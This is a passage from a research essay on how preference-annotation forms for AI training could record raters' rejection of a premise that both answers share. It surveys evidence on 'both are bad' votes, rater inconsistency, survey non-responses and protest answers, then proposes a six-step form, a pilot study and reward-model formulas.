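and otherwise prefers the better answer. Take the scores used earlier, where the commuter gives A and B 2 and 1, and the shopkeeper gives them −1 and −2. If both people have a threshold of 0, only the shopkeeper rejects the pair. If the commuter's threshold rises to 3, she rejects it too, although her opinion of the answers hasn't changed.

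When the models stay fixed, "both are bad" votes can become more common for three reasons. Voters may raise their standards, they may look more closely and notice more faults, or something else, such as harder questions or a change to the website, may make the answers worse.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes both early and late, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while ordinary ties stayed level. Yet the ranking held steady. When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. (That share had dropped during 2023, when the site had far fewer votes.)

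Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise. The share still rose by 1.57 points a month after the team adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the conversation, and by 1.30 points a month on easy English questions. Changes to the website don't seem to explain it either, since the share also rose in the periods between changes, by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how the team divided the time. But the voting log contains no text, so a subtler change in what people asked could account for some of the rise.

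A changing crowd doesn't explain the rise either. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month and found a rise of 1.90 points a month within individual voters. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though this figure comes from only 11,642 votes. The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in an office. For each month later that people arrived, their first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad", which suggests they had raised their standards somewhere else. Seeing a strong model in one round didn't make a voter harsher in the next, so the change seems to be gradual.

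None of this was visible in the site's overall figures. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved enough that a typical late one would be expected to score about 78% against a typical early one. The share of "both are bad" votes stayed about the same because voters became harsher as the answers improved.

This problem affects any label that marks an answer as unacceptable, including a label for rejected premises. Suppose 5% of raters click "I reject the premise" one year and 8% the next. The assistant's framing may have become worse, or raters may have become more alert to framing or more willing to complain. Rho and Lee's idea of using rejections to set a meaningful zero for a reward model has the same weakness, because the zero shifts when raters' standards change. The Arena data can't show whether raters applied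 a higher threshold or examined answers more closely. They also can't show whether any of the new rejections concerned a premise, since the threshold model treats an objection to a premise both answers share as lower quality in both.

Chen and colleagues propose keeping a fixed set of reference pairs and measuring how verdicts on them change. They tested this on 18 unchanged models, estimating each month's drift for a model using only pairs that didn't include it. Subtracting that drift cut the models' average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. For a dataset of rejected premises, the builder could mix the same old questions and answers into the queue every few months. Fixed text is a stricter reference than fixed models, because the models still have to answer new questions.

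The choice of reference pairs matters more for premises than for general quality. Suppose rejections rise by 3 points on pasta recipes and by 10 points on plans for faster traffic. Three of those 10 points look like general pickiness, but the other 7 may be a real change in what people think streets are for. If every reference pair were about traffic, subtracting the rise in the references would erase that change. For a related reason, Chen and colleagues advise platforms to report a current measure of satisfaction alongside the adjusted one, in case users' needs have really changed.

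### What ties say about easy questions

A rejected premise can also be recorded as a draw, especially on forms without a "neither" button. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a draw means that two models are equally good. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 questions from Chatbot Arena for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. Ignoring draws when calculating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating method.

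Tang and colleagues count only wins, losses and draws, so their draws, which made up 30% to 40% of the votes in their datasets, may include votes against both answers. In Chen and colleagues' data, ordinary ties (18.7%) and "both are bad" votes (17.0%) add up to about the same share, so nearly half of Tang and colleagues' draws could be rejections of both answers. The extra draws on easy questions probably aren't rejections, because Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes were slightly less common on easy English questions (14.7%) than on English questions in general (17.2%). The obvious explanation for those extra draws is that both models get easy questions right.

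The most subjective questions had fewer draws than average. People disagree about aims most on such questions, so we would expect more draws there if objectors usually voted for a draw. Tang and colleagues suggest that creative tasks may provoke stronger preferences. Or objectors may pick the answer that annoys them less, as the shopkeeper did on the original form. Either way, a high rate of draws is poor evidence of rejected premises.

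### Ratings with no opinion behind them

A non-attitude is a reply from someone who has no real opinion on the question. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when a survey asked them the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the human feedback used to train AI contains many such replies.

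The researchers searched PRISM for people who had scored the same answer to the same question more than once, and found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a model's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, because nothing in the text gave anyone a reason for a strong view. Another 14 looked like constructed preferences, which are opinions people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, not ratings in general.

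An objection to a premise could vary from day to day in the same way. If the shopkeeper has just nearly been run over, he may notice at once that answer A puts cars first, but on another day he may notice only that it is nice and short.

The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests were, flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. It measured inconsistency by comparing how widely a person's scores varied within one theme, such as financial harm, with how widely they varied across random groups of that person's ratings. This measure doesn't use repeated questions, so the flipped verdicts may not be due to careless rating.

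A rater's scores can vary widely for principled reasons. If the shopkeeper gave car plans 5 points and pavement plans 90, his scores on the theme of "streets" would vary widely, and the filter might remove him for having a firm view. The raters whom the team classed as more consistent were also stricter, by about 13 points out of 100, so removing the others favours one side of a disagreement. In simulated panels of five people, majority verdicts flipped for 17 requests when the team used only the more consistent half of the raters, but also for 11 when it used only the less consistent half. This shows that labels depend heavily on whose ratings count, but not that the original labels were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

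### Reasons for choices people didn't make

Asking for a reason may not be a good way to catch careless votes, even though someone who hasn't read the answers should struggle to give one. An experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched your choice, suggests this. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave 50 people 20 pairs of answers each from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed the answer the person had supposedly picked and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the other answer.

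People didn't point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One person had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

The method made the swaps hard to spot. The page didn't show the original pair or whether the participant had chosen A or B, and few people care about the subjects it covered. Some participants probably noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps and some of the written reasons described the answer the person had originally chosen. Wu also cites earlier experiments on moral and political opinions, in which people caught a third to a half of the swaps at the time. The shopkeeper would probably notice a swap more often in answers about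 his own street than in answers about the morning star.

More importantly, the experiment swapped one answer for the other, and an objection like "Both answers assume the street is for cars" would be just as true after a swap. Wu's result is a good reason to distrust explanations of why A beat B, but a much weaker reason to distrust explanations of why someone rejected both. A researcher could test the second kind by changing a "neither" vote into a vote for A and seeing whether the rater complains.

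Careless votes are also hard to detect after training. Wu trained reward models on data in which some preferences had been randomly reversed. Reversing 10% of the preferences lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few developers would investigate.

### What pollsters learned from "don't know"

Pollsters have long disagreed about whether to list "don't know" as an answer to opinion questions. In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described "floaters", people who say "don't know" when a survey offers that choice but give an opinion when it doesn't. One view is that the option saves floaters from inventing opinions. The other, associated with Jon Krosnick, is that it encourages people to satisfice, or settle for an easy answer to avoid the work of thinking.

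In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and colleagues tested the two views with nine experiments in three household surveys. The no-opinion option appealed most to people with the least education, and offering it reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest. Many survey organisations have followed their advice and left the option out.

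Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this again online with 4,810 Americans and eight political questions. Everyone could skip a question, but only a randomly chosen half were shown a "don't know" option. Participants who weren't shown it skipped 10 out of 19,240 times, while those who were shown it chose it or skipped 2,868 times, or 15%. On the estate tax question, 38.5% of those shown the option chose it.

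Both views were partly right. Participants who had the option were more confident in the opinions they gave, especially on the estate tax, so the option probably removed some guesses. But on most questions it made little difference to the balance between support and opposition, which is also what one would expect if people who had opinions chose it to avoid the effort of answering.

Participants later saw three of the questions again with different options. One person who had answered "don't know" about the estate tax found that option gone and wrote to the researchers that the new answer was "forced and therefore invalid". The shopkeeper could also object that his vote for A was forced.

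For a feedback form, the 10 skips are the most useful result. If hardly anyone declines to answer when that isn't a listed option, a lack of complaints in an optional comment box doesn't mean that raters accept the premise. But when declining is a listed option, people choose it for many reasons. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* summarises several that Krosnick and Leandre Fabrigar identified besides ignorance, including mixed feelings, a neutral view with no neutral option, a confusing question and doubt about what the points on the scale mean. Raters would probably use a lone "neither" button for all of these reasons. Similarly mixed reasons may explain why raters seemed to overuse the question flag in WebGPT, which led OpenAI to remove it.

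A person's knowledge of the topic is a partial clue. In Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, the option raised non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among people who knew little about politics and by about 10 among those who knew a lot. A shopkeeper who rejects two plans for his own street probably knows the subject well. A builder could therefore ask one or two easy factual questions about the topic and treat rejections from people who answer correctly as less likely to be non-attitudes. Using these questions as a strict filter would be a mistake, because someone can know nothing about traffic engineering and still object to living beside a fast road.

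### Protest answers in environmental economics

Environmental economists have the closest equivalent to a label for rejected premises. To estimate what a wetland or a quiet street is worth, they ask people how much they would pay for it. Some people answer zero because they don't want it or can't afford it, which is a true zero. Others want it but answer zero because they object to something about the survey, such as the idea that residents should pay. Economists call the second kind a protest response, and they identify it by then asking people why they answered zero.

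Suppose the town asks residents how much extra tax they would pay for a quieter Main Street. The shopkeeper badly wants a quieter street, but he answers zero because he thinks drivers should pay for it. Without a follow-up question asking why, the town would conclude that he doesn't care.

Economists usually delete protest responses before they calculate an average. Bradley Jorgensen and Geoffrey Syme argued in 2000 that this is unjustified. If 60 of 100 residents would pay $20 each, 20 give true zeros and 20 give protest zeros, deleting the protest zeros raises the average from $12 to $15.

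- If the town counts every zero, the average is $12.
- If it deletes the protesters, the average is $15.
- If the protesters actually value a quiet street at $30 each, the average is $18.

So both of the usual treatments can be wrong, and the follow-up question alone doesn't reveal the $30. Deleting protesters is also a problem if they differ from everyone else. Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014), in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, warn that it can bias the sample and make surveys hard to compare. NVIDIA's rule of dropping every sample with a "neither" vote carries the same risk, since nobody knows whether the people or topics behind those votes were typical.

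In *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010) reviewed 254 samples from 157 studies and found more protesters when a survey proposed an entrance fee. Many of the other features they examined had no significant effect. The result for fees suggests that some people protest against a particular premise, here the method of payment, and would stop if the survey changed it. They also found that most studies reported poorly how they had identified protesters and handled their responses, so the field's experience is less useful than the number of studies suggests.

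An earlier survey by the same two economists found that some people who agree to pay also hold protest beliefs. By analogy, a dataset builder who asks only "neither" voters for their reasons would miss everyone who objected to the premise but still picked A.

### Testing a rejection label

The cheapest test is to show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Those numbers imply roughly 190 to 400 items per rater, so the test works only for people who rate a lot and suits paid annotators better than ordinary users. A single repeat also proves little, because someone who picks at random among A, B and "neither" would repeat a "neither" vote a third of the time.

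Showing an item again helps to identify hasty votes and raters who have no opinion, but the taxpayer and the shopkeeper would both vote "neither" again, so they should be asked for their reasons. "What would have to change for you to accept one of these answers?" is a better question than "Why?", because the taxpayer can respond by asking for a cheaper plan and the shopkeeper by asking for a different aim. Some people who chose A or B should get the question too. Given Wu's results, the page should keep both answers visible, and a builder should trust a reason more if the rater gives much the same one when the item comes back.

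The most direct test is to change the premise. A builder would write two new answers to the Main Street question. A+ would be a much better version of A, with costs and traffic counts but the same aim. C would be the plan for wider pavements and slower traffic, written to the same standard as A+. Raters who voted "neither" would see both in random order and say separately whether each is acceptable.

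| Accepts A+? | Accepts C? | Most likely reason for the original vote |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The original answers were poor |
| No | Yes | The rater rejected the premise |
| Yes | Yes | The original answers were poor, and the rater is open to either aim |
| No | No | Very high standards, or an objection to something A+ and C share |

C might do well just because it is a better answer. To check this, the builder could ask people who want faster traffic to judge how well A+ serves that aim, and people who want a quieter street to judge how well C serves theirs. The builder should also show both new answers to some of the raters who originally chose A. If those raters accept C as often as the "neither" voters do, the "neither" button isn't identifying people with a different aim.

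This test takes more work than the others because someone has to identify the premise and write a good answer without it. It also checks only the premise the builder thought of. A resident who thinks the town should leave Main Street alone would reject both A+ and C, and without his written reason, his votes would look the same as those of someone who is very hard to please.

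## How could an annotation form record a rejected premise?

A form could record a rejected premise by including a separate option for it, asking the rater to write the premise down, and checking whether an answer without it is acceptable. Researchers have tried most of these steps on other tasks, but not together.

### Can people write a premise down?

People can write down a premise that is a factual mistake, at least when somebody has already pointed it out. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, had annotators look for false presuppositions in questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", the Reddit forum that WebGPT also used. Each annotator read a question with its most upvoted comment and followed three steps:

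1. Discard the question if it was subjective or made no sense, or if the comment was useless.
2. Treating the comment as correct, decide whether it showed that the question assumed something false.
3. If it did, write the assumption in one sentence and the correction in another.

One question asked how pi is programmed into calculators. The comment explained that calculators need only enough digits for the next one not to matter. The annotator should write down the question's premise, that calculators contain the whole of pi, and then correct it to say that they contain only the first few digits.

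Two people annotated each question, and others settled disagreements by majority vote. They found a false presupposition in 2,202 of 8,466 questions, or 26%.

In a separate test on 186 questions, people who saw the comment scored 85 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed presuppositions against false alarms, while people who searched the web instead scored 71. The comparison is partly circular, because the comment had also determined the right answer. About a third of the second group's errors came from ambiguity, such as whether the questioner had made the assumption at all. Another 9% came from disagreement about whether the assumption mattered. For example, "Why do things look darker when wet?" presupposes that everything does. An annotator found exceptions, but the person asking only wanted to know why it happens.

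Step 1 would have excluded the Main Street example, because what a street is for is a subjective question. Evidence can't settle the shopkeeper's dispute the way it can correct a mistake about calculators. A form for him should therefore ask what he would replace the premise with, not what the correct premise is.

### Is the question or the answer at fault?

A form has to record objections to the question separately from objections to the answers. *PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) does part of this. The team took questions from reviews of scientific papers and asked the papers' authors to answer them. Before answering, an author could comment on the question, perhaps to call it imprecise or ask the team to remove it. An author could also mark a question as unanswerable and type a reason. The dataset has 579 questions, 112 of them unanswerable.

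Asking about the question first is worth copying, because people can then criticise a question and still answer it. But the team used the comments to rewrite or remove questions, and a rewritten question no longer shows what the commenter disliked. Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) went further in *TCMQA*, which uses exam questions on traditional Chinese medicine. They let practitioners flag a question as incorrect and left flagged questions out of their results. This makes the exam cleaner, but a project meant to study premises should keep the original question and the objection together.

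"Unanswerable" is also too broad a label. In PeerQA it means the paper doesn't contain enough information. Yu and colleagues examined 48 unanswerable questions from a similar dataset, QASPER, and found that a quarter had a false presupposition. One was how many annotators had worked on a project that had used none.

### Rejecting every answer

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI assistants can tell when to set aside a preference they remember. In one example, a user who likes mouth-numbingly hot food is ordering a bowl to share with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. To check the test materials, two annotators read 400 situations with four candidate replies each and selected all the replies they found acceptable, or none. A separate "uncertain" label distinguished annotators who couldn't decide from those who rejected all four replies.

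Having annotators judge each reply separately gives more information than a "both are bad" button, but agreeing on rejection is still difficult. At least one of the two annotators rejected every reply in 46 situations, and both did so in only 20 of them.

### Objections that change nothing

X runs Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write and rate notes on social media posts. Its help page describes the purpose as adding context to "potentially misleading posts". A volunteer who thinks a post is fine can reject that premise by writing a note that classifies the post as "not misleading". Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) preserves one such note, which starts with "NNN" ("no note needed") and in which the volunteer argues that nothing in the post is misleading.

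Volunteers use this option often. Wack and Warren (2026) found in *Fact-check?* that 19.6% of 3.13 million notes had this classification, though some of them confirm a post's facts rather than argue against having a note. X's rules keep all such notes from appearing under posts, however helpful other volunteers find them, so only other raters see the objection.

The rating form had a different problem. In March 2022, X stopped giving "not misleading" notes a status, explaining that raters often called them unhelpful because the post didn't need a note. Wack and Warren found that raters that year gave this reason in 11% of their "Not Helpful" ratings for "not misleading" notes, but in 49% of those for notes that called a post misleading.

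The reason probably meant different things in the two cases. A rater who chooses it for a note calling a post misleading may think the post is fine. A rater who chooses it for a note that already calls the post fine probably thinks the note is pointless. The labelling instructions in *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a dataset of these notes, use only the second meaning, reserving the reason for trivial or redundant notes. A box marked "premise" could become just as ambiguous unless its wording makes clear whose premise the rater rejects.

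### A six-step form

The form below is a new proposal that combines these parts, and it is untested.

1. **Which answer is better?** The rater compares A and B on the project's usual scale.
2. **Is either answer acceptable?** The choices are A, B, both, neither and "I can't judge".
3. **If neither, what is the main problem?** The rater picks one option, or "not sure":
   - Quality: "A better answer with the same aims and assumptions could satisfy me."
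   - The answers' premise: "Both answers take for granted something I reject."
   - The question: "The question takes for granted something I reject."
   - The rating task: "Choosing between these answers doesn't make sense to me."
4. **What is taken for granted?** The rater writes the premise in one sentence.
5. **What should replace it?** The rater writes another sentence.
6. **Is this new answer acceptable?** A model answers the original question again using the replacement. The rater judges the result and says whether it still depends on the rejected premise.

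At step 3, the taxpayer who only wants a cheaper plan would choose "quality", and the shopkeeper would choose "the answers' premise". A resident who wants the town to leave Main Street alone would choose "the question". The shopkeeper would also choose "the question" if the user had asked how to get cars through faster. Someone who thinks outsiders shouldn't rank plans for the town would choose "the rating task". That objection should go to the people who designed the project, and the rater can skip step 6.

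Here is the shopkeeper's complete record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What should our town do about Main Street? |
| Answer A | Retime the signals and add a turning lane |
| Answer B | Ban parking to make room for a second lane each way |
| Why the follow-up appeared | The rater rejected both answers |
| 1. Better answer | A |
| 2. Acceptable answers | Neither |
| 3. Main problem | The answers' premise |
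| 4. Rejected premise | "Main Street is there to get cars through quickly." |
| 5. Replacement | "Main Street should have fewer cars and more room for people on foot." |
| 6. New answer | C: Widen the pavements and slow the traffic |
| Is C acceptable? | Yes |
| Does C depend on the rejected premise? | No |

The form still records his vote for A, so the project keeps everything the ordinary form would have collected. But his record now differs from the commuter's, which ends at step 2 with A marked acceptable.

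The project should keep the commuter's exact words. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the authors' written answers varied widely in quality despite detailed guidelines, so they had GPT-4 produce cleaner versions alongside the originals. Tidying a premise is riskier because a model could change "fewer cars" to "a balance between all road users", which is a different opinion and one the commuter might share.

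Step 6 checks whether the earlier answers describe the real problem. If the shopkeeper had written only "Both answers are about cars", the model might have proposed a bus lane, and his rejecting it would have shown that the sentence was too vague.

The model may also fail to drop the premise. Lu and colleagues had eight models write answers for pairs of situations, one where a remembered preference fitted and one where it didn't. The models followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs scored. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for the self-serve urn, and Claude Opus 5 recommended skipping the urn and walking to another shop. When the researchers told models that a true preference might not apply, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 71% to 54%. The other four models tested this way changed by less than six points, and two got slightly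 worse. An instruction to drop a named premise is more direct and may work better, but the rater should still check that the model followed it.

### Who should get the follow-up?

Most raters should see steps 3 to 6 only after rejecting both answers. If a project has 1,000 items and these steps take three minutes per item, completing them for every item would add 50 hours of work. If raters reject both answers on 15% of items, completing the steps only for those items would add 7.5 hours.

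That would miss people who accept an answer despite disliking its premise. The project should therefore also send a random 10% of items through the whole form, with the opening question changed to "Do these answers take for granted anything you reject?" This would bring the extra time to just under 12 hours. The software has to select the items before the rater votes, so the vote can't affect the selection.

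Random items show how many objections the shorter route misses. Suppose a larger project collects 1,000 random items. Raters reject both answers on 150 items and name a rejected premise on 40 of those. They accept at least one answer on the other 850, but name a rejected premise on 34 of those. A follow-up that appeared only after raters rejected both answers would have caught 40 of the 74 objections, or 54%.

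Asking people to look for a premise may also make them find one they don't care about. Yu and colleagues' qualification instructions told workers that the comment would point out a wrong assumption in 30% to 40% of cases. The form should not state an expected rate. On the random items, it should also ask, "Would this make you reject an otherwise good answer?" Someone who noticed that a few things look lighter when wet could then answer no.

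Some pairs should contain answers with different premises, for the reasons given earlier. Seeing C might also help the shopkeeper notice what A assumes, as the Reddit comment helped Yu and colleagues' annotators, but it might suggest an objection he didn't have before. The project should therefore also include pairs whose answers share a premise, and record which kind of pair each rater saw.

The full form is too much to ask of someone using a chatbot at home. After a thumbs-down, a shorter version could offer the four options from step 3 and one line for the premise.

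### Paying for the extra time

WebGPT's question flag ended the task, so a bored rater could use it as a shortcut. This form has the opposite problem, because rejecting both answers adds work. Suppose a rater earns $0.50 for a comparison that takes two minutes, or $15 an hour. If the three-minute follow-up is unpaid, a rejection lowers that rate to $6 an hour, and raters will soon learn to mark an answer as acceptable even when they object to both.

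Paying $0.75 for the follow-up would restore the $15 rate. Paying much more would reward people for inventing objections. Hourly pay is simpler. Yu and colleagues paid their annotators $13 an hour and the people who checked disagreements $18. But hourly pay doesn't solve the problem if a manager also counts how many items each person finishes.

Quality checks can also penalise annotators for rejecting a premise. Yu and colleagues removed annotators if checkers judged more than 10% of their work invalid. This is reasonable when annotators are looking for factual mistakes, but a checker who wants faster traffic might call the shopkeeper's premise invalid. Checkers should judge whether his sentence is clear and describes something the answers assume, even if they disagree with him.

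### When do two people reject the same premise?

One rater might write "Main Street is for getting cars through" and another "Drivers' time matters most." Software that counts shared words would rate these as very different, but "The street is for cars" and "The street isn't for cars" as nearly identical. Yu and colleagues' results show that such a count reveals little. Copying the question scored 45 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct presupposition, while their trained models scored 48 and 49.

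Human readers should do better, though not perfectly. Yu and colleagues had two trained students score written presuppositions on whether the question really made them and whether they were false. The students agreed about 65% of the time, even though these were factual matters and they could consult the comment.

For rejected premises, two readers who don't know the raters could sort pairs of sentences into "same premise", "overlapping" and "different". Yu and colleagues used a similar distinction when they looked for duplicate questions, separating paraphrases from questions with a similar purpose but a different meaning or different assumptions. Of the 104 questions they checked, 32% fell into the second group. "Drivers' time matters most" might count as overlapping with the shopkeeper's sentence, since someone could reject it and still want a busy road for buses and deliveries.

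Raters can also use step 6 to check whether they share an objection. If an answer that satisfies the shopkeeper also satisfies the other rater, they probably do. If it doesn't, they may still reject the same premise but want different replacements, so a reader should compare the sentences they wrote before deciding whether they reject the same premise.

The commuter and the shopkeeper don't have to agree about whether to reject the premise, because their records should differ. But everyone who reads the shopkeeper's record should be able to identify the same objection.

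Raw agreement is misleading when a label is rare. Lu and colleagues' two annotators also judged whether each user's request was natural and answerable, and they agreed on 97.75% of 400 cases. But one annotator objected to three requests and the other to six different ones, so Cohen's kappa was −0.01.

A project should therefore report agreement on the rare label itself:

specific agreement = 2a / (2a + b)

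Here a is the number of cases where both annotators used the label, and b is the number where only one did. The result is 0 for those requests. For the situations where annotators rejected every reply, it is (2 × 20) / (2 × 20 + 26), or about 61%, although the two annotators agreed on 93.5% of cases overall.

### A pilot that could fail

A useful pilot needs to know in advance which raters reject which premises. Two weeks before it starts, 120 raters could take a survey about 20 disputed aims, such as whether a main street should mainly serve people driving through or people who walk, shop and live there. Each rater would then judge 50 pairs of answers:

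- Twenty pairs take one side of an aim from the survey for granted. The same pair goes to people on both sides, so any difference in their objections can't come from the quality of the answers.
- Ten pairs have a serious factual error planted in both answers.
- Twenty pairs answer everyday questions, such as requests for recipes.

The project would assign 40 raters at random to each of three versions of the form. The full version is the one described above. The random version has the same steps, but the follow-up appears on randomly selected items, regardless of any rejection, so raters have no reason to avoid "neither". The short version has only the comparison, a "neither" button and one question for those who press it: "What would have to change for you to accept an answer?"

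At step 6, half of the new answers would keep the rejected premise and improve everything else, as in the test of a rejection label described earlier. The team should publish its criteria for failure before collecting any data. These would be reasonable:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Raters who share the answers' aim choose "the answers' premise" about as often as those who reject it | The option doesn't detect rejected premises |
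| Raters choose that option for planted errors about as often as for disputed aims | Raters can't separate premises from quality |
| Raters who name a premise accept improved answers that keep it as often as answers that replace it | The written premise wasn't the real problem |
| Specific agreement between readers who match premises is below 60% | The sentences are too vague to combine |
| Raters reject fewer pairs on the full version than on the random version | Raters are avoiding the extra work |
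| On random items, most premise objections come from people who accepted an answer | The follow-up appears too rarely |
| The short version finds as many clear premises | The extra steps aren't worth their cost |

The 60% threshold is a judgment call, roughly equal to the agreement that Lu and colleagues' annotators reached on rejecting every reply.

The proposal is most likely to fail because of the last row. A single well-worded question takes less work than the full form, and the shopkeeper could answer it well with "It should be about people on foot." The full form would then be justified only if step 6 showed that it captures objections that a reader of that sentence would misinterpret.

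The pilot is large enough to detect a big effect. Forty raters judging 20 disputed pairs make 800 judgments per version, about 400 of them by people who reject the aim. If those people name the premise 20% of the time and the others 5%, the counts would be about 80 and 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If the rates are 3% and 1%, the counts would be about 12 and 4, and the team would need a bigger study before drawing a conclusion.

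The survey covers only premises the researchers thought of, and it may prompt raters to notice those premises. Someone should therefore read every premise that raters write about the everyday questions, where unexpected objections are most likely to appear.

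## How can a model be trained on rejected premises?

A developer can have a model write a new answer without the rejected premise, check that answer with the rater, and train on the new comparison. Simpler methods can teach a reward model that both answers in a comparison failed, but not why. Researchers have tested parts of this on film reviews, robot arms and puzzles, but not on objections to premises. Better preference data may come too late in training, because models already accept most framings before they see any preference data.

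### Giving "neither" a score

Rho and Lee treat "neither" as a third option with its own score. They adapt a model by the economist Daniel McFadden, in which random noise shifts each option's score and the person picks the highest total. With a standard assumption about the noise, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(neither)))

As in the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Rho and Lee use that freedom to fix the score of "neither" at 0. Since exp(0) = 1, the probabilities become

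P(A) = exp(r(A)) / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The votes of the commuter and the shopkeeper now look different:

| Rater | Score of A | Score of B | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Shopkeeper | −1 | −2 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

When either rater picks an answer, they still choose A 73% of the time. But with enough votes, a developer can now also recover the level of each score, because r(A) = log(P(A) / P(neither)). A score above 0 means the rater would choose that answer more often than "neither".

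In Rho and Lee's film-review test, a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, continued the openings of reviews, and a continuation counted as acceptable if it was positive. A sentiment classifier, rather than people, scored each continuation from −1 to 1. The researchers added noise to those scores and to the 0 assigned to "neither", and the option with the highest total became the label. The noise was large enough that, by the formula above, a simulated rater who saw two completely negative continuations would still accept one of them 42% of the time.

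The paper's main result is a 70% cut in reliability failures, meaning unacceptable continuations that the system approved, from 210 to 63. Both figures came from the same reward model, but with different cut-offs. The 210 came from generating 32 candidates and approving the best one if it scored above 0. The 63 came from generating two batches of 16 and requiring a score above 0.60 after the first batch or 0.75 after the second. With two batches and a cut-off of 0, the system approved 225 unacceptable continuations. The 70% therefore measures the benefit of a stricter cut-off, which "neither" votes make easier to set, but not how much those votes improved the reward model. The stricter system also recognised only 65.7% of acceptable continuations, down from 95.4%.

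That could be a good trade for a town's public assistant that can pass difficult questions to a human planner.

The method can also make the trained model more likely to write answers that raters haven't seen. In the earlier example, the model starts by writing A and B 49% of the time each and C, the plan for wider pavements, 2% of the time. Suppose the reward model has no evidence about C and scores it 0. If it has learned only that A beats B, it might score them 0.5 and −0.5, and the best policy would write C 1.8% of the time. If "neither" votes have pushed A and B down to −1 and −2, the best policy would write C 7.5% of the time. But a plan to paint Main Street purple would get the same boost if it also scored 0, because the votes lower the scores of A and B without showing which other plan is better. The reward model also can't distinguish the shopkeeper's objection from that of the taxpayer,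 who might give the same two scores because both plans cost too much.

A developer who uses this method has to keep the "neither" votes in their natural proportion. Discarding half of them raises every score by log 2, or 0.69, under Rho and Lee's formula, so an answer that should score −0.5 would look acceptable. NVIDIA drops every sample with a "neither" vote, which leaves no such votes to set the zero point.

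### How Sparrow used the same idea

DeepMind had trained a reward model in much the same way three years earlier. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. Raters chose the best of several replies but could also mark all of them as bad. The paper's appendix gives the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

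loss = a × L_evidence − (1 − a) × log(exp(r_chosen) / Σ exp(r_i)) + b × (Σ r_i)²

The first term measures how badly the model predicts whether a reply is plausible and supported by its evidence. The middle term shrinks as the chosen reply's score rises above the others. The appendix omits this term's minus sign, which is needed for a smaller loss to mean a better prediction. The last term pulls the scores in each comparison towards a total of 0, and the numbers a and b weight the terms.

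When a rater marked every reply as bad, Glaese and colleagues added an imaginary reply with a score of 0 and treated it as the winner. Leaving aside its weight, the middle term then becomes log(1 + Σ exp(r_i)), the same expression that Rho and Lee's model gives for a "neither" vote. It equals 2.41 if the scores of A and B are 2 and 1, and 0.41 if they are −1 and −2, so training lowers the scores of rejected replies. Glaese and colleagues report that this and the evidence term improved the reward model.

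However, Sparrow's team intended 0 to be the average score, so a reply below 0 was worse than average, and the average reply about streets may assume that traffic should move faster. The imaginary reply also appeared only after a rejection, so a vote for A showed that A beat B but not that A was good enough. The last term worked against rejections too. Scores of −1 and −2 add up to −3 instead of 0, so training would pull them partly back towards 0.5 and −0.5, the scores at which the shopkeeper and the commuter look the same.

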